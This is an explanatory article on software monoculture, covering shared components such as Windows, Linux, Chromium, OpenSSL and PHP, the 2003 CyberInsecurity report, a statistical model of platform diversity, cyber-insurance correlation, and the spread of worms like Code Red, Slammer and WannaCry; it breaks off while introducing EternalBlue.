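# Software monoculture and single flaws with internet-wide reach

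## What is a software monoculture?

A software monoculture is a population of computers that run the same code and therefore share its flaws. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field planted with a single variety of a crop. Computers that run Windows are one example. Phones, web servers and televisions that run the Linux kernel are another, even though they are different kinds of machine.

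Shared software matters for security because someone who finds a way into one system has often found a way into many others. Finding these flaws used to take scarce human skill, but AI is changing that. Microsoft (2026) told investors in April that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security rules. Suppose a web shop runs a program that accepts pictures from customers and uses the size the sender states instead of measuring it. A picture with a false stated size can then corrupt the program's memory. This flaw is a vulnerability even if nobody ever uses it. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, in this case a picture that corrupts the memory in a way that benefits the sender. Many vulnerabilities never have an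 exploit.

A *patch* is a change to the code that removes the flaw, such as a new version of the shop's program that measures the picture itself. It protects only the machines that install it, and many machines never receive one. Jungco (2026) reported in *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* that more than 40% of Android devices no longer receive security updates. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that an attacker learns of before a fix is available. If a criminal group finds the picture flaw in March and the maker first hears of it in May, the group has had a zero-day for two months.

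Software flaws commonly allow two kinds of damage. *Remote code execution* means running one's own commands on a machine over the network, as when a stranger uploads a malicious picture to an online shop and the shop's server carries out the stranger's commands. *Local privilege escalation* means going from limited access on a machine to full control of it, as when a student with an ordinary account on a university computer becomes its administrator. Attackers often need both, because a carefully configured web server program has few rights on its own machine, and an attacker who takes it over must still get past the operating system's restrictions to gain full control. In a monoculture, remote code execution is more alarming because it can work on machines the attacker has no access to yet.

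### The code behind one web page

Most of the code that delivers a web page was written by people other than the visitor and the site's owner, as when someone with a Windows laptop uses Chrome to open a small shop's page.

Chrome's engine comes from Chromium, an open-source project that Google leads, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. The engine reads the page, draws the text and pictures, and runs the small programs that most pages contain. Every site a person visits can therefore give the engine new material to process, including sites that criminals run. To reach the shop, the browser opens a connection through Windows. The Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and what each program may access, and it sends the data over the connection.

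Before the browser and the server exchange private data, they have to agree on secret keys. Each does this with an encryption library, which is ready-made code that other programs include. Servers commonly use OpenSSL. Chrome uses BoringSSL, which Google split off from OpenSSL in 2014, so the browser and the server can share old code even though their libraries have different names.

The data then arrives at a machine that most likely runs Linux. The Linux kernel passes it to a web server program, which works out what the visitor wants. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technology behind websites, found in July that 43.9% of websites on Linux used the web server Nginx, 24.1% used LiteSpeed and 20.0% used Cloudflare's server. The shop's page probably doesn't exist yet as a finished file, so the web server hands the request to a language runtime, the program that executes code written in a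 particular programming language. The runtime looks up the goods and prices and assembles the page. If the owner built the shop with WordPress, the popular publishing system, that runtime is PHP, because WordPress is written in PHP. W3Techs' *Usage of PHP as server-side programming language broken down by content management* (2026) accordingly reports PHP on 100% of WordPress sites.

Last, the server records the visit in a log. Larger programs usually leave this job to a logging library, and Log4j is a common choice for Java programs. A log entry often contains text that the visitor supplied, such as the browser's name, so even this layer handles input from strangers.

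Each of these pieces is a *shared component*, software used inside many otherwise different systems. The shopkeeper may have chosen only WordPress, and the rest came with it. Flaws in different components also endanger different people. A flaw in Chromium endangers the shop's visitors, while a flaw in PHP endangers the shop and its customer records. Neither danger depends on which software the other side uses. A flaw in the Linux kernel may endanger both the server and the shopkeeper's phone.

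### How many machines run the same code?

The *installed base* of a component is the number of machines that have it. For most components, nobody can count those machines directly, so the published figures are proxies.

Microsoft counts the Windows devices that are active in a given month. Google has counted Android devices in much the same way, and Android Central's *Google announces that Android has over 3 billion active devices* (2021) reports its most recent count. StatCounter, a web analytics company, counts page views on the million or more websites that carry its tracking code. Galov's *Mobile and Desktop Operating Systems Market Share* gives StatCounter's results for September 2026. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, counts requests, the messages in which a browser asks for a page or part of one. Cloudflare (2025) breaks these requests down by browser,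 and TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) gives a later figure from Cloudflare's data. W3Techs counts websites in both *Usage of Linux as operating system broken down by content languages* (2026) and *Usage statistics of PHP for websites* (2026).

| Component | Figure | Date | Unit of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, all versions | over 1.6 billion | April 2026 | devices active in a month | Microsoft |
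| Windows | 76.36% of desktop use | September 2026 | page views | Galov, from StatCounter |
| Android | 3 billion | 2021 | active phones, tablets, televisions and cars | Android Central, from Google |
| Android | 69.17% of mobile use | September 2026 | page views | Galov, from StatCounter |
| Linux on web servers | 62.5% | September 2026 | websites with a known operating system | W3Techs |
| Chrome | 68.6% | July to September 2026 | web traffic from human visitors | TechnologyChecker, from Cloudflare |
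| Edge | 7.4% | 2025 | web requests | Cloudflare |
| Samsung Internet | 2.3% | 2025 | web requests | Cloudflare |
| PHP | 70.5% | August 2026 | websites with a known server-side language | W3Techs |

People misread even the simplest of these figures. Windows Latest (2026) reported that 1.6 billion PCs run Windows 11, but Microsoft's statement was about Windows devices in general. In September, Windows 10 still accounted for 27.83% of desktop Windows page views.

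Classification errors and bots can also distort page-view figures. In mid-2026 StatCounter misfiled a large part of desktop traffic as "Unknown", so Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* (2026) reported Windows at 56.55%. Galov estimates the error at more than fifteen percentage points. Soon afterwards Linux appeared to pass 10% of desktop use in North America. Windows Latest blamed bots, and Cloudflare's numbers for the region support this, with Linux at about 16% of desktop traffic when bots are included and roughly 4.7% when they are not. Page-view figures count a bot once for every page it loads but miss an office PC that never opens a browser, even though an attacker on the office network could still reach that PC.

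Percentages of websites measure numbers of machines even less directly, because a hosting company may put thousands of small sites on one server and a large service may spread one site over thousands of servers. Most of the sites counted are small, and small sites are more likely to use PHP. In W3Techs' *Usage of PHP as server-side programming language broken down by ranking* (2026), PHP's share falls from 71.9% of all sites to 57.8% of the 1,000 highest-ranked. The Linux figure, however, is probably too low. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of Linux for websites* (2026) puts Linux on 61.7% of sites in July and the wider Unix family, which includes Linux, on 91.9%. Much of the gap is likely to be Linux servers that don't report their exact operating system.

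Many servers host no public website. For servers of every kind, Humphrys Computing's *Server operating systems* repeats a 2024 estimate that 45% run Linux and 35% run Windows Server, but says it is unclear whether the estimate counts servers running or servers sold. This makes the estimate too uncertain to rely on.

Including Android changes the estimate of Linux's reach more than any of these corrections. Linux had only 4.54% of desktop page views in September, but Android uses the Linux kernel, and the three billion Android devices of 2021 outnumber the Windows devices of 2026 by nearly two to one. Phone makers ship different versions of the kernel with their own changes, so the *exploitable share*, the part of the installed base on which a given exploit works, can be far smaller than the whole. PHP versions also vary, with 62.5% of PHP sites running version 8 and nearly all the others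 running version 7 or 5, for which the PHP project no longer issues fixes.

Chrome, Edge and Samsung Internet, which are all built on Chromium, together made about three-quarters of the requests that Cloudflare saw in 2025. That total includes Chrome on iPhones and iPads, which runs on Apple's engine instead and made about 7% of mobile requests, by Cloudflare's figures. Subtracting those requests lowers Chromium's share slightly, and adding smaller Chromium browsers such as Opera and Brave raises it again.

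None of these surveys counts OpenSSL. Browsers normally send their name with each request, and many web servers send theirs with each reply, but the encryption library is usually not named. W3Techs tracks which authority issued a site's security certificate, but has no category for the encryption library. Nginx and Apache, another common web server, normally use OpenSSL, so a large part of the web relies on it. Mail servers, routers and other equipment not covered by website surveys use it too, so any count of the machines that use OpenSSL is a rough estimate.

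### Visible and hidden monocultures

The difficulty of counting copies of OpenSSL reflects a difference between two ways computers come to share code. A company that puts Windows on every desk knowingly joins a vendor monoculture. It can list the machines, and it has only one supplier to watch, because Microsoft writes and distributes the patch when a flaw appears.

A hidden monoculture arises when different products contain the same library. A hospital might buy its appointment system, backup software and door locks from three different firms and still have three copies of one library. The firms may not know this, because the libraries their programmers include can in turn include others. A library that a program contains only because another of its libraries needs it is called a *transitive dependency*. Log4j spread this way into products whose owners had never heard of it. Flaws in such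 a library also take longer to fix, because its maintainers must publish a corrected version, and each product's maker must then build it in and release an update, before the hospital can install anything.

Browsers fall somewhere between the two. On Windows, Cloudflare saw 69% of requests come from Google's Chrome and 19% from Microsoft's Edge in 2025, and both browsers use Chromium's engine. In Russia, 44% of requests came from Chrome and 33% from the domestic Yandex Browser, which also builds on Chromium. A Russian user who switches from Chrome to Yandex Browser therefore changes supplier but keeps most of the engine's flaws.

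### Why so many computers share code

Software such as Windows is expensive to develop, but each additional copy costs almost nothing to make. The producer with the most users can therefore spread its development costs most thinly, and can then charge less or spend more on the product. Open-source components such as Linux, OpenSSL and PHP are the extreme case because they are free, so a newcomer has to be enough better to justify the trouble of switching.

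Compatibility then helps whichever product is already ahead. People buy Windows because it runs the programs they need, and programmers write for Windows because so many people buy it. On web servers, the use of one product encourages the use of others. Hosting companies offer Linux, a web server, PHP and a database as a ready-made package, and W3Techs' *Usage of PHP as server-side programming language broken down by web servers* (2026) reports PHP on 95.5% of Apache sites. Preinstallation also helps, but not always enough to put a product ahead. Edge comes with Windows, yet Chrome's share there is more than three times as large.

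Microsoft's Edge browser shows how strong the pull toward shared software is. Microsoft used to develop its own engine for Edge, but in December 2018 it announced that it would rebuild the browser on Chromium, giving better compatibility with websites as a main reason. If one of the richest software companies in the world would rather share an engine than maintain its own, smaller firms have little reason to develop one.

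Another reason to share encryption code and kernels is that home-made versions are usually worse. Encryption code can pass every ordinary test, encrypting and decrypting messages correctly, and still leak its key through tiny differences in how long each calculation takes, or pick "random" numbers that an outsider can predict. Specialists therefore advise programmers to use an established library. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, many of which operate particular pieces of hardware, and a firm that wrote its own kernel would need equivalent code for every device it wanted to support. Few outsiders would check the result, and its main security advantage would be that an exploit for it wouldn't work anywhere else.

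So a buyer who picks the common component is usually making a sensible choice, and often the safer one for that buyer. But each additional machine running the same code makes an exploit for it slightly more valuable, which gives attackers slightly more reason to look for one. Almost all of that added risk falls on other users of the code. In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued that the dominance of Windows had become a security risk in itself.

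## Is it more dangerous for everyone to run the same software?

Sharing software makes a very large loss more likely, but it doesn't by itself raise the average number of machines that attackers take over each year. This follows from a short calculation, and people who have argued about software monoculture since 2003 mostly disagree about whether its assumptions fit real computers.

### The 2003 report

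*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called the dominance of Windows a danger to society when Windows had 94% of the US consumer market. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned about Microsoft's monopoly during the US antitrust case, published the paper. According to the association, Geer and his colleagues reached their conclusions independently.

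They began by identifying two kinds of computer attack that could threaten a whole society. One hits something unique and indispensable, such as the system that handles emergency calls. A government can protect a few such systems with experts and money. The other, which they called cascade failure, spreads from machine to machine without stopping. No government can post an expert at every home and office computer, and worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next) moved quickly among these machines because nearly all of them had the same flaws.

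Spare computers don't solve this problem if they run the same software. An identical spare helps when a disk wears out, because two disks seldom wear out on the same day, but a worm can infect both machines. Keeping backups in the same place is a similar mistake. When one of French company OVHcloud's data centres burned in 2021, some customers also lost their backups, which were in the same building (Lopez and Nkameni, *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, 2026). Because identical machines share the same flaws, Geer and his co-authors wanted different kinds of computers in use, and they proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details that rival programs needed to work with Windows and Office. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company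 and an applications company, since that would leave two monopolies.

The report also made a separate argument about software quality. It put Microsoft's operating systems at four to six times the code volume of competing ones, assumed that complexity grows with the square of the volume, and inferred that Microsoft's products should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. The report didn't count flaws, so the reliability of this estimate depends on the squaring assumption. The case against monoculture doesn't depend on the estimate, because a small, well-made program would pose the same problem if everybody ran it.

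Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report came out. Three years later, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) found that the idea had become respectable but very little had changed. The US House of Representatives had held a hearing and the National Science Foundation had given $750,000 to a study of diversity in computer systems, but the Department of Homeland Security still ran Windows.

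### Computers and potatoes

The paper relied on the farming comparison that gave monoculture its name. Bruce Schneier, one of its seven authors, later used the Irish famine of the 1840s as an example. Irish farmers had planted genetically identical potatoes and one rot destroyed them, whereas farmers in South America traditionally grew many varieties. But by then Schneier doubted how far the comparison went, as he explained in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010).

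Unlike blight, attackers choose their victims. Suppose an exploit costs 100,000 dollars to develop and earns one dollar for each machine it works on. A million identical machines are well worth attacking. If those machines are split among four platforms, with 250,000 on each, every platform is still worth attacking, though the attacker has to pay for four exploits. An exploit stops paying for itself only when the platforms are much smaller, such as twenty with 50,000 machines each. A rare platform can therefore be safer than a common one even if it is no better made.

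Popularity doesn't fully explain which software gets attacked, though. Mike Gunderloy, in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004), pointed out that the Apache web server was more common than Microsoft's but hadn't suffered comparable worms. He blamed Microsoft's poor workmanship and the number of people who disliked the company. But Apache servers were not immune. In 2002 the Slapper worm had spread among those running on Linux, through a flaw in OpenSSL.

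Software can also be repaired. Gunderloy's main complaint about the potato comparison was that a blighted potato is lost, while programmers can write a patch and send the same one to everybody. That advantage depends on people installing the patch. Geer and colleagues noted that the fix for the flaw behind the Slammer worm had been available for six months when the worm struck in 2003.

Updates can also make many systems fail at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines with no attacker involved. In November 2026 Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple all had outages within about a week. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, take these outages as a sign that the rush to patch flaws found by AI is breaking things.

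Schneier himself objected that computers are less alike than Irish potatoes. Two machines with the same operating system may have different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs. His example was the Storm worm, which infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. This weakens the comparison but doesn't refute it, because ten million machines is still a lot, and the fact that one worm stopped at 1% is little evidence of how far a better one could spread.

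### What diversity changes

Suppose a population of computers runs several platforms, with shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Each year, attackers break each platform with probability *p*, independently of the others, and take every machine on any platform they break. The expected loss is the sum of each share times *p*, which equals *p* because the shares add up to 1. If *p* is 0.1, the population loses an average of 10% of its machines a year, whether it runs one platform or fifty.

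The variance, which measures how far individual years stray from that average, does depend on the shares. Each platform contributes *p*(1 − *p*) times the square of its share, and because the platforms are independent, the contributions simply add up:

variance of the loss = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

The sum of squares is 1 when everybody uses one platform and 1/*n* when *n* platforms have equal shares. The table below shows the results for *p* = 0.1, with the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) in the last column.

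| Equal platforms | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing something | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30 percentage points |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 19% | 21 points |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.2% | 34% | 15 points |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 0.16% | 65% | 9.5 points |

Diversity thus replaces a small chance of total loss with a larger chance of partial loss. The two-platform row shows the minimum diversity that the 2003 report's 50% limit would require. Having two platforms makes total loss ten times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of losing at least half the machines. Geer and colleagues were therefore too optimistic, even under these favorable assumptions, in thinking their limit would make monoculture risk moot. Four or more platforms give much better results.

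The same sum of squares measures how concentrated a real population is. Competition authorities call it the Herfindahl index and use it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. By StatCounter's page-view counts, Windows has about 76% of desktop use and Linux about 5%. If everything else counts as one platform, the sum is about 0.62, the same as for 1.6 platforms with equal shares. Desktop computing is therefore less diverse than an even split between two platforms.

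### Why the average isn't enough

The average number of broken machines is the same in every row of the table, but the damage often grows faster than the number of machines that fail together. For example, a firm might have 100 computers and one technician, who needs an hour to repair each. If one computer fails, it is down for an hour. If all 100 fail together, the last one is down for 100 hours, and the total downtime is 5,050 machine-hours.

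With one platform and *p* = 0.1, the firm can expect 505 machine-hours of downtime a year. With four equal platforms it can expect about 168, even if platforms that fail in the same year always fail on the same day. The average number of broken machines is ten in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from shorter repair queues. A firm that considers the convenience of uniform software but not the queue will standardise too much. However, the technician has to know four systems, and if that makes each repair take more than three times as long, the saving disappears.

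When one bank's systems are down, its customers can often pay some other way, but not when every bank's are.

Running a mix of software raises the risk of some losses. An attacker who wants to steal a company's customer list may need only one way into its network. If the company runs four platforms and any of them will do, its yearly risk in the table is 34%, compared with 10% with one. Schneier objected in 2010 that a mixed network is less secure because a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component.

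He is right about a single network, but the 2003 report was about society as a whole. If four companies each standardised on a different platform, each would have one system to learn and a 10% risk, but the chance of all four being hit in the same year would be 0.01%. The best arrangement in this simple model is uniformity inside organisations and diversity between them. However, no company has much reason to pick the unusual platform, because it would bear the inconvenience and the others would get most of the benefit.

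### When rival platforms share parts

All of these figures assume that the platforms fail independently. This is the weakest part of the calculation, because competing platforms often share libraries.

Suppose the four platforms all include the same library, and attackers break that library in 2% of years. Each platform also has flaws of its own, just enough to keep its total risk at 10%. The average loss is still 10%, and the chance of losing something falls slightly, to 30%. But the chance of losing everything rises to about 2%, 200 times the earlier figure. Adding more platforms doesn't bring that chance below 2%, because a hundred platforms with the same library would also all fall in 2% of years.

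Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when two platforms fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. If every pair of platforms has the same correlation, the formula becomes:

variance of the loss = *p*(1 − *p*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)]

The variance can't fall below ρ*p*(1 − *p*), however many platforms there are. In the library example, ρ is about 0.18, so the variance with four platforms is about 0.035 instead of 0.0225. The shared library therefore cancels roughly a fifth of the reduction in variance gained by moving from one platform to four. It has a far greater effect on the chance of total loss, which was the concern in the 2003 report.

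In autumn 2026, PHP's maintainers fixed two critical flaws that could allow remote code execution. Their notice, which Schneier reproduces in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, warned everyone who used PHP to serve web pages, including users of the rival web servers Apache, LiteSpeed and FrankenPHP. A survey that counted only web servers would list these three as separate platforms. The maintainers thought the danger was greatest for one way of running PHP under Apache, so the failures were correlated but not identical.

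Even without a common library, products that need to communicate have to follow the same standards, as Schneier noted, so a mistake in a standard can end up in all of them. Attackers can also prepare for more than one target. Geer and colleagues cited the Nimda worm, which could spread through any of five separate vulnerabilities. An attacker who has exploits for all four platforms can use them on the same day, which looks to the victims just like a flaw in a common library.

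After the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, Geer argued in Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor* (2014) that complexity hides how much systems depend on each other. He thought small devices and the chips inside them had replaced Windows as the main monoculture in critical infrastructure. He gave the example of home routers, most of which were sold with software that was years out of date and that their owners could not update.

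He also doubted that anyone could estimate *p*. Engineers can estimate when a metal part will wear out because metal doesn't react to their estimates, but a human opponent does. The calculation is therefore much more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting what will happen next year.

AI may now be changing how much code people share. An AI system can write a program for one person or one company, and Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects such programs to be harder for outsiders to attack because outsiders usually can't get the code. That would create a kind of software diversity that was too expensive in 2003. But he also expects people to upload some of these programs to shared collections, where attackers can study them. AI-written programs can also use existing libraries, and programs that load the same library share its flaws. Charpentier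 (2026), in *Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk*, warns insurers that a company may be unable to reconstruct who reviewed the code or its dependencies.

### The cost of being different

The most practical objection to diversity is that it takes more money and attention. Continental Airlines seriously considered diversifying its software after Slammer disrupted its operations. Andre Gold, its director of information security, told eWeek that the airline would have had to hire specialists for each system, and that the decision came down to economics. Gunderloy doubted that a company's staff could secure eight web servers and five databases as well as one of each. Schneier came to agree, writing in 2010 that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff.

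They are saying that *p* in the calculation isn't fixed, because each platform may become easier to break when a company or a society spreads its experts over more of them. Suppose that going from one platform to four raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.2. The average loss doubles to 20%, and the chance of losing something rises from 10% to 59%, but the chance of losing everything still falls from 10% to 0.16%. So even a large drop in quality doesn't remove the protection against total loss, though the society has more ordinary break-ins every year.

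Popular code may also have a lower *p* because its makers can spend more on defending it. Microsoft can pay for far more security work on Windows than a small firm can on a system with a thousand users. But popular code attracts more attackers too, and neither Schneier nor Gunderloy measured which effect is larger. The answer probably differs between components. A free library can be in millions of products and have hardly any budget, because its users don't pay for it.

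Microsoft found a way to add some diversity without using several platforms. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would place important pieces of a program at random positions in memory each time. Many exploits require the attacker to know where those pieces are, so an exploit that works on one machine may only crash the next. According to eWeek, the method would block most of the memory tricks used in about two-thirds of worm attacks. Geer considered this a vindication. But the flaw is still on every machine, and random positions don't stop an attack that makes a program misuse one of its normal functions.

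Schneier had been less doubtful in 2006, when he told eWeek that the world was at even more risk than in 2003 and that companies accepted monoculture because it was cheaper. By 2010 he still called monoculture dangerous, but he thought protecting existing systems mattered more than diversifying them. He also wrote that two platforms are little better than one. That is a fair description of platforms that share most of their libraries, but two independent platforms would make total loss ten times less likely.

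### What insurers make of it

Insurers have to put a price on correlated failure, so they have studied it more closely than most. An insurer might have 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 130. It can safely charge each customer a little over $10,000. If all the customers depend on one platform and fail together, the average number of claims is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would need a huge reserve to survive that year.

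Böhme (2005), in *Cyber-Insurance Revisited*, concluded that the dominance of a few platforms makes insurers add a surcharge and may leave much of the market without cover. As a possible remedy, he suggested that insurers could charge less to customers on unusual platforms, because their claims wouldn't coincide with everyone else's. The lower premiums would give companies a reason to use less common platforms, which they otherwise lack.

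In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Böhme and Kataria (2006) distinguished the correlation between cyber losses within a firm from the correlation across firms. A dishonest employee may damage many of one firm's computers but rarely affects another firm's, whereas a worm can spread both within and between firms. Correlation within a firm affects whether it wants insurance, and correlation across firms affects what the insurer has to charge. The easiest risks to insure should therefore be those that can ruin one customer without reaching the others. Böhme and Kataria also estimated both correlations from records of attacks on networks of decoy computers. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed the correlation based on anecdotes.

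Recent work has moved from operating systems to cloud providers, which rent out computers and storage over the internet. Three of them supply over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), and each had a significant outage in 2025. Lopez and Nkameni model the providers much as the calculation above models platforms, but they use the amount of customers' turnover that depends on each provider instead of shares of machines, and they allow the providers' failures to be correlated.

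They then add a separate stress case, in which a provider fails for all its customers at once. They don't give this event a probability, because there have been too few such disasters to estimate one. The insurer instead chooses a weight, λ, for how much the stress case matters, and looks for the mix of customers that minimises:

½ × (variance in ordinary years) + λ × (total loss over the stress cases)

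The insurer also sets a target for expected losses, since its premiums depend on them. Lopez and Nkameni note that without the other terms, an insurer that wanted the most premium income would concentrate its customers among the riskiest providers. The stress term moves customers away from the more damaging providers, but only the variance term rewards spreading them out. If all providers would cause equally severe losses, the stress term comes to the same total however the insurer divides its customers among them.

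The insurance market hasn't developed quite as Böhme's argument would suggest. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, but they think weak demand explains more of the gap than short supply. Insurers say they could sell more, and premiums have been falling. In a 2024 survey by the reinsurer Munich Re, 33% of respondents gave price as a reason for not buying cover, and 26% hadn't known it existed. Still, insurers limit payouts and exclude some widespread disasters, so they may have spare capacity partly because they have declined the correlated risks that worried Böhme.

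Hidden shared libraries are a particular problem for insurers because they can link customers in different countries and industries. In *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*, Howard (2026) treats the autumn's PHP flaws as an example of how losses could accumulate. Currat and colleagues add that someone could use a future AI model to exploit known but unpatched flaws in common software, causing losses at thousands of insured organisations at once.

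To estimate such losses, insurers typically buy computer models from specialist firms and use them to simulate large numbers of possible disasters. Currat and colleagues count three major suppliers, whose models can give different results for the same customers. In *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk* (2025), CyberCube, one of these suppliers, links many of the worst simulated events to US operating system and cloud companies. It also reports that 75% of the top 40 American and European cyber insurers use its analytics, so a mistake in its model could lead many of them to underprice the same disaster.

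## How did one Windows flaw spread malware around the world?

On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began locking files on Windows computers in hospitals, factories and offices, and demanding money to unlock them. It used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. WannaCry was a worm, so each computer it infected started looking for others to infect. Worms have come closer than any other kind of attack to the worst case in the calculation above, in which attackers take over every machine on a platform they break.

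### How a worm grows

Many worms pick internet addresses at random and try to infect whatever answers. The older internet addressing system, which is still in wide use, has 2³² addresses, or about 4.3 billion. If *N* of them belong to vulnerable machines, each attempt has a chance of *N*/2³² of finding one. An infected machine that makes *s* attempts per second therefore finds vulnerable machines at the rate

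*K* = *s* × *N* / 2³²

As the worm spreads, more of its attempts hit machines it has already infected. If *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, only a fraction 1 − *i* of the hits are new infections. The number of machines doing the searching is proportional to *i*, so the infected share grows according to

d*i*/d*t* = *K* *i* (1 − *i*)

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver derived this equation in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) to explain a worm from the previous year. The same equation describes an epidemic in which anyone can infect anyone else. At first, the number of infected machines grows almost exponentially, with a doubling time of 0.69/*K* (0.69 is approximately the natural logarithm of 2). If *K* is 2 per hour, for example, the number doubles about every 21 minutes. Growth slows once most of the vulnerable machines are infected.

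If a flaw is on twice as many machines, a worm has twice as many to infect, and the number of infected machines doubles in half the time because the worm's random attempts succeed twice as often. Staniford and colleagues therefore expected worm authors to look hardest at software that is both common and uniform. But search speed (*s*) matters as much as the number of vulnerable machines (*N*), so a worm that searches very quickly can also spread well through a small population.

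The equation leaves out owners who install patches during the outbreak, machines switched off at night, and firewalls, which block unwanted connections. It also assumes the network can carry all of the worm's traffic.

### Testing the equation on Code Red and Slammer

The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Its first version hardly spread, because a mistake in its random number generator made every copy try the same list of addresses. Somebody corrected the mistake, and on 19 July the new version infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*. Both versions used the same flaw, for which Microsoft had released a patch weeks before. Most victims were home users and small businesses. *Code-Red* cites an estimate that recovering from the worm and its successors cost $2.6 billion.

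Code Red's author had programmed it to stop at midnight, but machines with wrong clocks kept it running, and it spread again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues estimated that *K*, the number of machines each infected machine initially compromised per hour, had fallen from 1.8 to 0.7. Since *K* is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, they concluded that owners had repaired more than half of them by then. Moore, Shannon and claffy still counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, which suggests that fewer owners had acted.

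Slammer began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached over 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte message that needed no reply, so each infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Infected machines averaged about 4,000 attempts per second each, compared with about 11 for Code Red, which had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply.

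These numbers give a *K* of 0.07 per second for Slammer and a predicted doubling time of about 10 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, which is close but measures something slightly different. The paper estimated that each infected machine initially infected 7 others per minute, or one every 8.6 seconds. The total doubles faster than that, because new victims start infecting others before the 8.6 seconds are over. With a *K* of 7 per minute, the equation gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. The paper's doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red seems to have the same problem, and should be about 26 minutes.

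Comparing the values of *K* is fairer. The table lists *K* for both worms and for a computer simulation by Staniford and colleagues.

| Case | Attempts per second | Vulnerable machines | Predicted *K* | Measured *K* | Doubling time from measured *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 | 300,000 | 2.5 per hour | 2.6 per hour | 16 minutes |
| Code Red | 11 | 359,000 | 3.3 per hour | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | 23 to 26 minutes |
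| Slammer | 4,000 | 75,000 | 4.2 per minute | 7 per minute | 5.9 seconds |

The equation matches the simulation almost perfectly but is off by up to a factor of two for the real worms. Slammer probably grew faster than predicted because it had more than 75,000 machines to infect. The 75,000 figure is a minimum because a fault in Slammer's random number generator kept researchers from detecting some infected machines. About 125,000 vulnerable machines would explain the measured growth. Code Red may have grown more slowly than predicted because some of the 359,000 machines it infected were switched off or hard to reach for part of the day.

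Slammer contained no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks. The same researchers' article *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) mentions cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and emergency call terminals that stopped working in Bellevue, Washington. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the victims' hard drives. Many network operators blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every vulnerable machine.

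Staniford and colleagues had already worked out that worms could spread even faster. They simulated a worm that started with a list of likely victims and whose copies avoided repeating each other's attempts. It infected almost all of 300,000 machines in about 15 minutes with only 100 attempts per second. With a nearly complete list, they thought a worm could infect most vulnerable web servers in under 30 seconds. They also described a slower "contagion worm" that would spread only through connections people make anyway, such as visits to websites, so its traffic would be hard to tell from normal use.

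Moore and colleagues also concluded that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of fewer than about 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour. Attackers had thought that populations this small were too thinly spread for a worm that searches at random. A year later, the Witty worm showed that Moore and colleagues were right. It infected about 12,000 machines that ran one company's security products, most within 45 minutes, and damaged the data on their disks. A small installed base limits how many machines a worm can infect, but it no longer guarantees that the worm will spread slowly.

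### EternalBlue, from patch to worm

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. The flaw was in the code for SMBv1, an old version of the file-sharing protocol that Windows still supported so that it could work with older equipment. When this code converted a list of file attributes from one format to another, it could miscalculate the space it needed and write past the end of the memory it had reserved. Anyone who could send messages to the file-sharing service could use this error to run commands on the machine without a password. Nobody at the machine had to click on anything, so a worm could use the flaw to spread without human help.

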